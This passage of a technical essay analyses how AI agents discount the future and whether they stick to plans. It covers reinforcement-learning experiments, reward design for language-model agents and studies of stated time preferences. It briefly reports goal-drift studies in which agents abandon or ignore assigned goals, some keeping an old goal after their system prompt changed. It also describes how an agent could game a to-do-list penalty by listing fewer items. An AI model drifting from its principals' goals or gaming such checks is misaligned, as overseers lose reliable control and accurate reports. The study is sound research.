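Moghimi and colleagues ran a larger comparison on 50 Atari games, with three training runs per game and 10 million steps per run. They tested their committed agent, which shifts weight towards its patient heads as the episode goes on, against four others.

| Compared with | Games in which the committed agent did better | Median gain |
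|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic agent that resets its weights | 39 of 50 | 18.14% |
| The same agent with the time as an input | 33 of 50 | 8.02% |
| Multi-horizon agent that acts on its most patient head | 36 of 50 | 17.0% |
| Ordinary exponential agent, γ = 0.99 | 40 of 50 | 51.3% |

The median gain over the resetting agent falls by more than half when that agent also receives the time, so access to the time seems to account for a good part of the original gap. The remaining gain is unlikely to be pure chance, since 50 tosses of a fair coin give a split at least as uneven as 33 to 17 only about 3% of the time.

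The resetting agent probably has the same shared-choice backup as the committed one. Moghimi and colleagues say that the time-aware version differs from the committed agent only in its weights, but they don't write out the resetting agents' targets. If the backup is shared, the experiment compares a committed learner with one that aims at a sophisticated policy.

A higher score doesn't show that an agent is committed. The reported scores are undiscounted sums of clipped rewards (rewards limited in size before they are counted), and neither agent maximises this sum. A committed agent should instead do best on the hyperbolic return measured from the start of the episode.

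Patience could explain much of the gain. Under hyperbolic discounting with k = 0.05 and a clock that runs from the start of the game, one more step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by 0.952 at first, by 0.992 after 100 steps and by 0.999 after 1,000. The committed agent is therefore very patient for most of a long game, while the resetting agent stays as impatient as it was at the first step. When late points count as much as early ones, the more patient agent has an advantage whether or not it follows its original plan.

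The agent that acts on its most patient head provides a partial check, because its discount factor is about 0.9985 throughout. The committed agent still beat it in 36 games. However, neither exponential agent received the time as an input, so access to the time may have caused some of this difference too. The comparison lacks a patient exponential agent that receives it.

Moghimi and colleagues also calculate the best plans for a small grid with six possible end points. If the agent cares only about expected reward, an exponential discounter with γ = 0.8 should go to the second-nearest end point, and a hyperbolic one with k = 1 should go to the nearest. The agent's choice of end point therefore distinguishes between these discount functions, but not between planning modes. Naive, sophisticated and committed hyperbolic agents would all go to the nearest end point, because its reward only becomes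 more attractive as they approach.

### Impatience or reversal in wealth management

In another experiment, Moghimi and colleagues trained agents to invest money and decide which of two goals to pay for. The agent starts with 100. The early goal costs 100 and is available halfway through the task, while the late goal costs 150 and is available at the end. In the most informative version, the task lasts 30 periods and the late goal is worth twice as much as the early one.

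The hyperbolic agent (k = 0.05) paid for the early goal in 43.8% of simulated episodes, compared with 27.5% for an exponential agent (γ = 0.99). It achieved the late goal less often, in 58.7% of episodes compared with 69.8%. With only 10 periods, the early-goal figures were 28.3% and 25.7%, a small gap given the variation between training runs.

Impatience alone is enough to explain the larger share of early goals, which Moghimi and colleagues take as a sign of both impatience and preference reversal. Rewards can arrive at only two dates, so the discount function affects the best plan only through the ratio between its weights at those dates. In the 30-period task, this ratio, d(30)/d(15), is 0.70 for the hyperbolic agent and 0.86 for the exponential one. An exponential agent with γ = 0.9765 would also have a ratio of 0.70, so its best plan would be the same as the hyperbolic agent's.

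An exponential agent would need γ = 0.964 to match the hyperbolic agent in the 10-period task. No single exponential agent can match it in both tasks, so hyperbolic discounting makes a difference across tasks of different lengths. But this compares the plans an agent makes at the start of two separate tasks, and doesn't show an agent changing its mind during either one. The learned policies also measure delay from the start of the task, so if training succeeds, they are committed and their preferences don't reverse partway through.

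### Can a stationary agent reverse its preferences?

Schultheis and colleagues criticise the design of Fedus and colleagues because its static policy fails to model preference reversals, and Moghimi and colleagues repeat the criticism. But the agent that Kurth-Nelson and Redish trained reverses its preference with a static policy, one whose choice probabilities depend only on the current state. It favours the reward of 50 from 100 steps away and the reward of 10 at the point of choice. It needs no clock to do this because the early and late choices are different states.

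The disagreement comes largely from three meanings of "reversal". For Kurth-Nelson and Redish, an agent ranks two rewards, then ranks the same two again when they are closer. Schultheis and colleagues formalise the idea by asking whether someone who receives the same offer again later, with the same delays, would make the same choice. Moghimi and colleagues use an example in which both choices can be offered at the same moment. Someone prefers $1 now to $1.10 one step later, but prefers $1.10 after 366 steps to $1 after 365.

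The table shows what each kind of clock allows under hyperbolic discounting, if the agent's state includes how far away the rewards are.

| Comparison | Clock resets, policy has no time input | Clock runs from the start |
|---|---|---|
| A near and a distant pair of rewards, both judged at the start | can choose differently | can choose differently |
| The same two rewards, judged again as they approach | can switch to the sooner one | never switches |
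| The same offer, made again later in the same state | never switches | can switch to the later one |

The criticism of static policies is correct for repeated offers. But when rewards come nearer, the agent with the running clock is the one that can't reverse its preferences, because time rescales its weights on later rewards without changing their ratios.

The two possible switches also go in opposite directions. An agent whose clock runs from the start becomes more patient the longer it survives. An agent whose clock resets becomes less patient as the reward gets close, as people do when they give in to temptation. A researcher who wants to model such lapses therefore needs a clock that resets, but does not need to give the agent time as an input.

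The labels in these papers don't reliably indicate an agent's planning mode. Moghimi and colleagues call the method of Fedus and colleagues time-inconsistent in most of their paper, but they list it among "prior precommitment algorithms" in the conclusion. An agent that re-ranks its options at every step with fixed weights isn't committed in the sense used here. Kurth-Nelson and Redish use "precommitment" to mean binding oneself, and the agent that does so in their experiment is sophisticated.

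### Weights that depend on the state

*Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) describes an agent that learns its weights instead of using fixed ones. The agent keeps ten tables of values with discount factors from 0.5 to 1, and a small network sets the weight of each table based on the current state. This is meant to let the agent adapt its planning horizon to the task without anyone tuning the discount factor by hand.

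The agent trained on three grid tasks in sequence, with 4,000 episodes of each and ten runs in total. In the first task it collected 40 scattered rewards, and in the second it had to reach a goal while avoiding lava. The third offered a jackpot worth 36 points, which disappeared after 2,116 steps, and eight small rewards worth 4 points combined. The agent scored between 36 and 40 in all runs. It learned to reach the jackpot every time but collected the small rewards less reliably.

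The learning rule is similar to the one in the 2010 experiment. Every table learns with Expected Sarsa, which averages over the actions the agent might take next under its actual policy. All ten tables therefore evaluate the same policy, as with a shared-choice backup. If the weights were fixed, the agent would aim at a sophisticated policy.

However, Samiei and colleagues train the weights to fit the undiscounted total reward. This is equivalent to exponential discounting with γ = 1, for which naive, sophisticated and committed planning coincide. An agent that fitted the target perfectly would therefore have no time inconsistency.

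In practice, the agent put most of its weight on discount factors below 1, and the weights varied between tasks and runs. Its effective discounting can therefore change from one state to the next, and it might abandon a plan on entering a state with different weights. This would look like a preference reversal, but the new weights would have caused it, not the shorter delay. The scores can't show whether this happened. None of the three tasks gave the agent a way to bind itself to a plan.

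## Language-model agents that replan at every step

A language-model agent consists of a language model and a program that calls it repeatedly. At each call, the model receives a text, its context, which can include the user's instructions, earlier actions, the results of tools such as a web search, and any plan written so far. The model replies with its next action, and the program carries it out. The agent has no value heads or backup targets that would indicate its planning mode. Because the model can reconsider everything at each call, the mode depends largely on what the context contains and how the model uses it. But the three modes differ only if the agent's preferences can change with time, and the usual training does little to make them change.

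### Rewards for whole tasks

Reinforcement learning for these agents usually applies no discount. A checker marks the final answer or runs tests on the finished code, and the model receives one reward for the whole attempt. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports that nearly all training frameworks for language models set γ = 1, and *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) also gives this as the typical value. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that if success earns 1 and failure 0, the expected undiscounted total is the probability of success. An agent that maximises this probability has no preference reversals. Unless it learns something new, the continuation that offered the best chance of success when it planned ahead is still the best when it gets there.

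A fixed penalty per step also keeps the agent's choices consistent when it replans. Suppose each step carries a penalty c, the agent has taken n steps, and an option needs m more. The total penalty is c(n + m). Since cn is the same for every option, it doesn't affect the choice.

Recent training reports describe more complex penalties. *One Policy, Any Budget* (2026) trains search agents with a reward term that is given only for correct answers and grows with the share of the budget left over. With this term, the best way to continue depends on how much the agent has already spent. In *FrogNano* (2026), a coding agent earns 1 for a success that uses at most N tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. A success that uses n tokens, where n is greater than N, earns 1 − α ln(n/N).

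Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar penalty for a commercial coding agent:

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1−q)),

where x combines the tokens, tool calls and turns in an attempt, and k and q set the curvature. One more unit of effort costs (1 + kx)^(−q), the slope of this curve. As q approaches 1, the slope becomes 1/(1 + kx), which is the hyperbolic discount function with effort in place of delay.

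This curve doesn't make the agent time-inconsistent, because x counts effort from the start of the attempt and never resets. The agent could become inconsistent if it lost track of the effort already spent. Take k = 1 and let q approach 1, so that C(x) = ln(1 + x). Suppose an agent uses 3 units of effort exploring some code and can then make a quick repair for 1 more unit or a thorough one for 5 more. The thorough repair earns 0.8 more. Its extra cost is ln 9 − ln 5 = 0.59 when effort is counted from the start, so the agent plans the thorough repair. If the count restarts after the exploration, the extra cost is ln 6 − ln 2 = 1.10, and the agent makes the quick repair instead.

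Other reports use reward terms that can make an agent more or less persistent. *LexiHorizon* (2026) gives search agents a limited bonus for tool calls when their answer earns some reward. *Marathoner* (2026) adds 0.5 if a second language model judges that the agent did something highly valuable late in a long run. *K2-Horizon* (2026) instead lists tool-call penalties for three of its five specialist training runs. The late bonus in *Marathoner* might even encourage an agent to save good work for the end. But each term scores the run as a whole, so an agent that keeps track of the run has no reason to re-rank its plans.

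Some projects do discount rewards, but exponentially. *GEM* (2025) trained a small model to find a hidden number between 1 and 50, telling it after each guess whether the number was higher or lower. Lower discount factors made the model use fewer turns, approaching the roughly 5.6 that binary search needs. *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025) also discounts rewards exponentially from turn to turn. By Strotz's theorem, neither method produces preference reversals.

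*Kevin* (2025) trains a model to improve programs for graphics chips over several turns. One return it tested can rank the same options differently at different turns, even though its discounting is exponential. This return credits each turn with the largest discounted score from that turn onwards. Suppose the first program scores 5, and the next turn can bring a safe 6 or an even chance of 10 or 0. With γ = 0.8, the gamble has the higher expected return at the first turn, 6.5 against 5, because the 5 still counts if the gamble fails. At the second turn, the safe option is better, at 6 against 5, because the return no longer includes the earlier score. Adding up the discounted scores instead of taking the largest avoids this conflict. In the experiments, the sum with γ = 0.4 worked best over eight turns.

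If a designer did use non-exponential weights, the way training assigns credit would also affect whether the agent was naive, sophisticated or committed. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, compares several attempts at the same task and gives every token in an attempt the same score (*Resolving Action Bottleneck*, 2026). Hyperbolic weights in that score would count delay from the start of the attempt, which would favour a committed policy.

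### Where reversals could still come from

A language model first learns to predict human writing, and may pick up people's tendency to favour the present from it. *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (2023) estimated discount rates from a GPT model's choices and found that they varied with the language of the prompt. The 95% interval for the rate was 1.95 to 2.21 in languages whose grammar marks the future strongly, and 1.72 to 1.95 in those that mark it weakly. The money on offer was the same in every language, so the difference probably reflects the text associated with each.

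Instructions can also make an agent favour the near term. A fixed deadline, as in "Finish what you can by 5 June", causes no reversals. But if the agent is told to "Concentrate on what helps this week" and rereads that instruction every day, the cut-off keeps moving. Work that takes ten days to pay off then never seems worth starting, though the agent would find it attractive if someone else had already brought it within a week of paying off.

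A third source is having several users. A team might tell its assistant to give everyone's wishes equal weight, although some members want results today and others care mainly about next year. If the assistant replans with equal weights at every step, it can abandon its earlier plans, as the household robot did.

### How the context sets the mode

Suppose a user tells an agent to count today's effort in full and all later effort and benefits at half. The agent can move a company's data to a cheaper system. This takes 1 unit of effort on the first day, for preparation, and 16 on the second, to finish the move. The company then saves the equivalent of 30 units. The numbers match the gym problem with β = 1/2 and δ = 1, so the whole plan is worth 6 on the first day, but finishing it is worth −1 on the second.

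| What the agent does at each step | First day | Second day | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rereads the objective without its earlier plan | prepares | stops | naive |
| Sees its earlier plan but ranks the options again | prepares | stops | naive |
| Predicts its next choice correctly and acts on the prediction | does nothing | nothing to finish | sophisticated |
| Sees its earlier plan and follows it | prepares | finishes | committed |
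| Sees the start date and counts delays from it | prepares | finishes | committed |

Having a plan in its context is therefore not enough to commit the model to it. The model also has to treat the plan as settled, or judge its options by the discount weights it had on the first day.

An agent that follows a written plan may not act as a committed agent would when something unexpected happens. Suppose the second day's work turns out to have a reward of −40 instead of −16. Finishing is now worth −20 + 15 = −5 under the first day's weights, so a committed agent stops, but an agent that follows its plan exactly finishes anyway. A written plan produces committed behaviour only if it covers such surprises or the agent revises it using the first day's weights.

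Sophistication also depends on an accurate forecast. An agent might stay away from the task because it expects to give up on the second day, when it would have finished. Because it would have finished, preparing was worth 6, and staying away was a mistake. This agent fits none of the three modes, but it could easily pass for a sophisticated one because nobody sees what it would have done on the second day.

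### Summaries, memory files and subagents

When a long task outgrows the context, the program must shorten or remove some of the text. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* describes agents that periodically replace their history with a summary and continue from the original prompt plus that summary. The prompt still contains the full objective, but the agent keeps its plan only if the summary includes it. If the objective favours the present, each summary that omits the plan makes naive behaviour more likely. A summary that omits the effort already spent can make the agent count its effort from zero again, as in the example of the two repairs.

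In long searches, *LexiHorizon* keeps the agent's full record of reasoning and actions, but only the recent tool outputs. The agent can still see and follow its plan after the findings that justified it are removed, but it is less able to tell when the plan should change.

Cursor trains its agent to write its own summaries. One attempt can contain several stretches of work linked by summaries, and the final reward applies to every token the model produced in the attempt, including the summaries. Training therefore makes the model less likely to write summaries that lose important information. If finishing a plan raises the final reward, training should also favour summaries that pass the plan on.

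Cursor also penalises the agent for leaving items on its to-do list unfinished. This penalty resembles those that Strotz described for departing from a plan, except that the trainer imposes it. It makes following a written plan more attractive, but the agent can also avoid it by writing a shorter list, or none. An agent that finishes every item may therefore have learned to list fewer items.

A memory file, which the agent can read in later sessions, can support either commitment or foresight. A written plan helps the agent carry it out later, while a note such as "prepared on Monday, gave up on Tuesday, lost 1" gives the agent the record of lapses it needs to become sophisticated. But if the agent can edit the file, it can rewrite the plan in a later session when it prefers to stop, so the file is a commitment device only if changing it is impossible, difficult or penalized.

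Handing work to a subagent, a separate model call with its own context, can have a similar effect. If the main agent orders a subagent to move the data and cannot cancel the order, the work goes ahead on the second day. If the main agent instead passes on the user's priorities and leaves the decision open, the subagent finds that finishing is worth −1 and stops. In that case, the system as a whole is naive if the main agent started the preparation expecting the subagent to finish. A sophisticated main agent would predict that the subagent would stop, so it would not start the preparation.

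### Stated choices between sooner and later money

Most evidence about time preference in language models comes from questions about money. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models a list of eight choices between a sooner and a later payment. The later payment was always 20 cents in four weeks. The sooner one, paid in one week, fell from 20 cents to 13 in one-cent steps. Each model named the first question at which it would switch to the later payment, and that switch point gives a discount factor for the three weeks between the two dates.

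The researchers repeated the list with instructions to be future-oriented or present-oriented, and with roles such as a finance minister or someone living through a disaster. The future-oriented and present-oriented discount factors could differ by at most 0.33, and only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini came close to that. GPT-4o's answers sometimes became less patient under future-oriented instructions. Grok-3 and Gemma gave identical answers in all trials, while answers from GPT-4o and the smaller Llama model were spread across the list. Most of these models' answers don't show a stable preference that could then reverse.

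The list also can't identify the shape of a discount function. A model that switches at 19 cents has a ratio d(4)/d(1) of about 0.95, with time in weeks. Exponential discounting with γ = 0.983 per week gives this ratio, and so does hyperbolic discounting with k = 0.018. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting with δ = 0.983 gives it for any β, because β cancels when neither payment is immediate. The test would therefore miss even an extreme bias towards the present.

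In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) used a standard questionnaire with 27 choices between a smaller sum today and a larger one later. They scored it by fitting the hyperbolic curve 1/(1+kt), where t is the delay in days and k is the discount rate, so the results assume hyperbolic discounting and don't test for it. The fitted k was 0.0025 for Qwen3-4B and 0.0016 for Qwen3-8B, Gemini and Claude, compared with 0.013 for people. At these rates, a payment loses half its value after 400 days for Qwen3-4B, 625 days for the other three models and about 77 days for people.

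This patience largely disappeared when the researchers kept the smaller sum fixed and varied the later one, up to 20 times the smaller, to find the amount at which the model changed its answer. Qwen3-4B changed its answer on 26 of the 27 items, with a median k of 0.018, higher than the human figure. Qwen3-8B did so on only 8 items, with a median k of 0.057.

Asking for written reasoning changed the results again. The number of items on which Qwen3-4B had a switch point fell to 10. It chose $31 today over $620 in a week, having earlier cited inflation as a reason to take the $31. Qwen3-8B's count rose from 8 to 12. The discount function fitted to a model therefore depends on how the question is presented. An agent whose preferences vary this much with wording might change its mind between two steps because its context is worded differently, even if the delays stay the same.

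In a second test, Rios-Sialer and colleagues checked whether models respect a deadline. They gave each of 30 models 960 prompts offering a choice between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years. When the instruction was to maximise the benefit within one to five years, only the $20,000 could arrive in time. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 still chose the larger sum about half the time, mostly because of the order of the options. Several leading commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and the Claude family, chose correctly in 95 to 100% of cases, though the smaller Claude models used a simple rule that failed at longer horizons. Giving up on a distant reward can therefore be a mistake about dates, at least in weaker models.

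The same researchers then changed the preferences of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 by altering its activations, the numbers it computes as it reads. They trained a simple classifier to distinguish short-term from long-term answers using the activations, then added the direction it learned to the activations while the model answered. In the best setting, at layer 22, this raised the odds of a long-term answer relative to a short-term one by a factor of about 3.4. Adding the opposite direction made short-term answers more likely. Larger changes to the activations damaged the quality of the text.

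This intervention shows that something inside the model influences its stated patience, but not which discount function the model uses, because any change that gives more weight to later outcomes would favour long-term answers. The forced-choice evaluation had only 20 prompts, and the researchers call the evidence suggestive.

Other studies disagree about how steeply models discount and whether their choices follow a discount curve at all. *LLM economicus?* (2024) found that all the models it tested discounted more steeply than people, for sums up to $1,000 and delays from a month to 50 years. *Utility Engineering* (2025) offered models a choice between $1,000 now and a multiple of it some months later. A hyperbola fitted GPT-4o's answers closely, and hyperbolic fits improved with model size while exponential fits got worse. But *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that for most models, including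 several that reason before answering, the chance of choosing the later reward didn't change with delay and amount in the expected way. For those models, a fitted k summarises the answers but doesn't describe a rule that produced them.

*Utility Engineering* provides the best evidence that a language model's stated preferences could reverse, because it varied the delay and compared exponential and hyperbolic fits. But even a perfect hyperbolic fit would not show which planning mode the model uses. A choice between $1,000 now and $2,000 in a year involves no later decision, so naive, sophisticated and committed agents would all give the same answer, as in Pathworld.

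*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) tests whether models choose a smaller, immediate reward over a larger, later one, but prefer the larger one when both are far away. This pattern would count against exponential discounting. But the model answers both questions at the start, so the test can't show whether it would change its mind as the rewards approached, foresee the change, or stick to its first answer.

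### Drift from assigned goals

Studies of goal drift come closer to testing planning because they follow an agent through many decisions. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of a simulated share portfolio. Standing instructions in the system prompt told the agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The agent then received news articles and emails pressing it to pursue the other goal. The drift score was the fall in the share of the budget invested according to the assigned goal, compared with a run without this pressure.

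When the prompt simply stated the goal, scores after 30 steps ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to pursue profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those told to cut emissions. Drift fell significantly in every case when the prompt named one goal as the only one and told the agent to ignore the other. The agents were responding to messages that kept arriving, and the competing goals differed in content rather than timing, so these results provide little evidence about preference reversal.

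In another version of the task, which resembles following a plan, the agent first had to pursue profit, then recognise that it had enough money and return to cutting emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never made a misaligned investment in 240 runs of this kind, even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens of pursuing profit. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. Models failed to sell their old shares more often than they failed to buy the right new ones.

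The set-up gives no reason to call the failure to sell procrastination, although it looks a little like it. Selling wasn't an immediate cost with a delayed benefit, and nothing in the instructions gave extra weight to the present. The agents also kept doing what they had done before, whereas a naive agent drops its plan when an unpleasant step becomes due.

Arike and colleagues tested whether forgetting explained the drift by replacing the first phase with one repeated token, which kept the instructions just as far back in the context. Drift fell sharply in almost all cases. In another test, they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with meaningless strings. Drift increased with the number of these replies, which suggests that the models were copying patterns from their own history. They treat this result as suggestive because most of the correlations with the original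 results were not statistically significant.

Pattern-copying could also be mistaken for commitment. An agent that has written a ten-step plan and carried out the first six steps may do the seventh because it fits the sequence, even if the agent would rank stopping higher when asked. The agent still counts as committed under the behavioural definition if it also does what the original standard requires after a surprise, but copying doesn't ensure that it will.

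Newer models resist pressure better but often inherit drift from another agent. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the portfolio task with a stronger prompt and ten runs per condition. Over 30 steps, every model except GPT-4o-mini showed almost no drift. Each model then took over from a GPT-4o-mini agent that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly continued its drift. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

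When one agent hands work over to another, a successor that receives the full history may continue its predecessor's actions, whether they followed a good plan or were a lapse, instead of evaluating the objective afresh. Giving the successor only a short brief removes the pattern it might copy, but also omits much of the information about how the work has gone.

In a third experiment, Menon and colleagues let an agent pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote its system prompt to make emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept to the old goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, and the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons before acting mostly did too. Showing a model its objective at every step therefore doesn't guarantee that it replans from that objective. An agent designed to replan this way could look committed just because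 its history influences its actions more than its instructions do.

Unclear instructions explain some of the drift. GPT-5-mini did not fully follow the profit goal when the prompt left unclear whether the budget included shares it already held, but it followed the goal consistently once the prompt specified this. A preference reversal requires the agent to understand its objective and both options equally well at the two times, so that only the delay has changed. In these experiments, behaviour could have changed because of pressure, copied patterns, a changed prompt or ambiguous wording.

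### Forecasts of later actions

A sophisticated agent must predict its own choices accurately, and there is only indirect evidence on whether language-model agents can. Arike and colleagues asked each agent at the end of its run which goal it was following, and the answers matched behaviour well across models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which hardly drifted, never named a misaligned goal, while GPT-4o mini named one in most runs. But the agents could see their past actions when they answered, which made the task easier than predicting, before the first step, what they would do at the twentieth.

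Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that in some cases a model's written reasoning failed to predict even the answer that immediately followed it. Qwen3-4B, playing a heroin patient, wrote that it would prefer $14 today, then answered "later". In another case, it gave almost the same argument for taking $47 today whether the later payment was $924 or $925, but it chose the later payment when it was $925. These are small models in an artificial role, so the failures may not carry over to stronger agents. Still, they show why a written forecast should count as evidence of sophistication only if the agent's later actions match it.

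None of these studies tests planning mode directly. The money questions offer rewards at different times but no later decision. The portfolio tasks require many decisions, none of which involves a trade-off between sooner and later rewards. The studies also don't let the agent remove or penalise one of its own later options, as Kurth-Nelson and Redish let their simulated learner do.

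## How to test which planning mode an agent has

The plain gym problem can't distinguish an agent with own-choice backups from a naive one, or an exponential discounter from a committed or sophisticated agent. You can separate most of these pairs by also offering to remove the option of going home later, and by starting some episodes in the second state.

The predictions below are calculations from the definitions, not experimental results. They assume d(t) = 1/(1+t) and, for the own-choice agent, infinitely many value heads with fixed weights.

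### Three tests and their predictions

The plain test uses the original rewards of −1 for buying, −16 for exercising and 30 for the benefit.

The binding test adds another option to the first state, a membership that costs c more than the ordinary one and commits the agent to exercising. Naive, sophisticated, committed and own-choice agents all value it at −1 − c − 8 + 10 = 1 − c at the start, because it leaves no later choice to forecast.

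A sophisticated agent values the ordinary membership at −1, since it would go home after buying it, so it pays any c below 1 to be bound. Naive and committed agents value the ordinary membership at 1, so they pay nothing to be bound. Both buy the ordinary membership, but the committed agent then exercises while the naive one goes home.

An own-choice agent values the ordinary membership at 1.76, because its heads' values are based on different continuations, and the binding one at 1. It therefore refuses the binding membership even at a price of c = 0, where naive and committed agents are indifferent. Since indifference is hard to observe, an experimenter can pay the agent to accept. A payment of 0.5 is enough for naive, sophisticated and committed agents, but an own-choice agent needs more than 0.76.

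In the restart test, some episodes begin in the second state, as if someone had given the agent a membership. A committed agent that tracks time goes home in these episodes, because exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1 when the clock starts there. If it reached the second state by buying the membership, it exercises, as in the plain test. Naive, sophisticated and own-choice agents reset the clock at every step and go home in both cases.

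| Agent | Plain test | Binding costs 0.5 extra | Agent receives 0.5 to be bound | Episode begins in second state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | buys, goes home | refuses, buys ordinary, goes home | accepts | goes home |
| Sophisticated | stays out | accepts | accepts | goes home |
| Committed, tracks time | buys, exercises | refuses, buys ordinary, exercises | accepts | goes home |
| Committed, no time input | buys, exercises | refuses, buys ordinary, exercises | accepts | exercises |
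| Own-choice backup | buys, goes home | refuses, buys ordinary, goes home | refuses, buys ordinary, goes home | goes home |
| Exponential, γ = 0.9 | buys, exercises | refuses, buys ordinary, exercises | accepts | exercises |
| Exponential, γ = 0.5 | stays out | refuses, stays out | refuses, stays out | goes home |

A committed policy without a time input has to do the same thing in the second state however it got there. If all its training episodes began in the first state, it exercises after a restart too. If a share ρ of training episodes began in the second state instead, buying and exercising whenever possible earns (1 − ρ) − ρ = 1 − 2ρ on average, while always going home earns 0. The best such policy therefore exercises from both starting points if ρ is below one half, and from neither if ρ is above it.

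If the agent receives the time as an input, training should include some restarts from the second state with the time set to zero. Otherwise, that combination is absent from training, and the network's output for it shows how the network generalises rather than how it plans.

A committed agent without a time input and a patient exponential agent have identical rows in the table. A tester can distinguish them by offering choices between single rewards at the start. A hyperbolic agent with k = 1 is indifferent between a reward of 1 now, 2 after one step and 3 after two steps. An exponential agent that is indifferent between 1 now and 2 after one step would need 4 after two steps to remain indifferent.

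Published multi-horizon agents usually discount too slowly for these rewards to create a conflict. With k = 0.05, one step of delay lowers a reward's value by less than 5%, so naive, sophisticated and committed agents would all exercise. Replacing each step of the problem with 20 steps, mostly spent waiting, restores the discount weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3. The longer task also keeps three-step backup targets from making an own-choice agent look sophisticated.

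### What choices leave undetermined

These tests work only if the experimenter knows the agent's rewards. An exponential agent with γ = 0.9 that gets 1 from buying a membership and −40 from exercising would also buy and then go home. Experimenters can rule this out when they train a reinforcement learner, because they set its rewards, but they often can't when they observe a person or a language model.

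Skalse and Abate work out how much an observer can learn about an agent's rewards from its behaviour if the observer already knows its planning mode and discount function. They use noisy versions of the three modes, in which the probability of an action is proportional to an exponential of its Q-value. Adding the same amount to every Q-value in a state leaves these probabilities unchanged. They prove that, for naive and sophisticated agents, two reward functions produce the same behaviour exactly when their Q-values differ by one constant per state. They also prove that, for any choice of constants, some reward function produces those differences. The ambiguity is harder to describe for committed agents because their policy may depend on time, and Skalse and Abate leave its exact description open.

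The ambiguity matters when someone uses the inferred rewards to predict the behaviour of a different kind of agent. Skalse and Abate prove that if the observed agent and the new one weight a one-step delay differently, then for any reward function there is another that fits the observed behaviour equally well but predicts different behaviour for the new agent. This holds in every episodic task where the agent's actions affect the chance of reaching at least one non-terminal state. If the two discount functions differ only at longer delays, the theorem guarantees the problem only in some tasks.

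For example, a modified gym problem could give rewards of 11 for buying, −40 for exercising and −24 for leaving the gym, and keep the benefit at 30. A hyperbolic agent still values buying and exercising at 11 − 20 + 10 = 1, and buying and leaving at 11 − 12 = −1. In the second state, exercising is still worth 1 less than leaving. For an exponential agent with γ = 0.9, buying and exercising is worth 8.9 under the original rewards, so it follows that plan. Under the new rewards the plan is worth −0.7, so the agent stays out.

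In this example, uncertainty about the rewards doesn't make the planning mode harder to identify, because each of the four non-exponential agents would behave the same way under both sets of rewards in all three tests. The mode becomes much harder to identify when the discount function is also unknown.

Economists face that harder problem. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* proves that, for a sophisticated quasi-hyperbolic agent, any values of β and δ can fit any observed choice probabilities exactly, given a suitable utility function. Assuming that some differences between situations affect only future utility usually narrows the possibilities to finitely many pairs of β and δ, but in simulations, estimates of the product βδ were much more precise than estimates of either factor. The paper recommends looking for preference reversals and for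 willingness to restrict later choices. That supports giving the binding test the most weight, since no exponential agent gives up reward to lose an option unless it gains something from the binding itself.

A tester can also infer an agent's preferences and planning mode together. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, modelled someone walking through a small town to find a meal. The shortest path to a vegetarian café passes a doughnut shop. A naive walker sets out for the café and gives in at the shop, while a sophisticated walker takes a longer route to avoid it. The model assigns probabilities to combinations of the walker's tastes, beliefs, discount rate, randomness and planning mode, then updates them based on the route taken.

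The model gave two explanations for the naive route: the walker was either very random or naive. If naive, the walker had to prefer the café to the doughnuts, but not by enough to resist them. The sophisticated route had a third explanation, that the walker might have been heading for a noodle shop without knowing it was closed.

In another case, the walker chose doughnuts on two days out of three and took the long route to the café on the other. The model still gave a probability of 0.59 that the walker preferred the café. A version that ignored time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the café visit as noise.

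Evans and colleagues compared the model's inferences with people's judgements. When 120 people knew that the walker had accurate information and had gone to the café before, they gave the highest ratings to explanations based on giving in to temptation or avoiding it. Without this background, people's judgements and the model's inferences both favoured false beliefs or simple preferences over time inconsistency. In the three-day case, 54% of 50 people inferred a preference for the café, which was close to the model's figure. These comparisons show that the model's inferences somewhat resemble people's judgements, but not that either are correct about the walker. The model also has no committed hyperbolic type, so it would have to explain such a walker's behaviour another way.

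Even when a test clearly finds the naive mode, it doesn't identify the cause. *Competitive Credit and Present Bias* (2026) describes borrowers whose preferences are consistent but whose discounting varies randomly. One of these borrowers who is certain of being patient later has the same preferences and beliefs as a fully naive quasi-hyperbolic borrower, so both fit the naive mode.

### Confounds and controls

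Exploration can make an agent buy a membership by accident. If the agent's policy doesn't need randomness, the experimenter can switch exploration off during the test. Otherwise, the rewards need to be large enough for the agent's preference to show despite the randomness. Suppose the agent chooses between the ordinary membership and going home, and the probability of each action is proportional to e^Q. A sophisticated agent then buys 27% of the time, and a naive one 73%. Multiplying all rewards by 5 and retraining changes these figures to 0.7% and 99.3%. The experimenter can measure the error rate directly by adding a dead-end membership, which costs 1 and only leads home, because buying it is a mistake in every planning mode.

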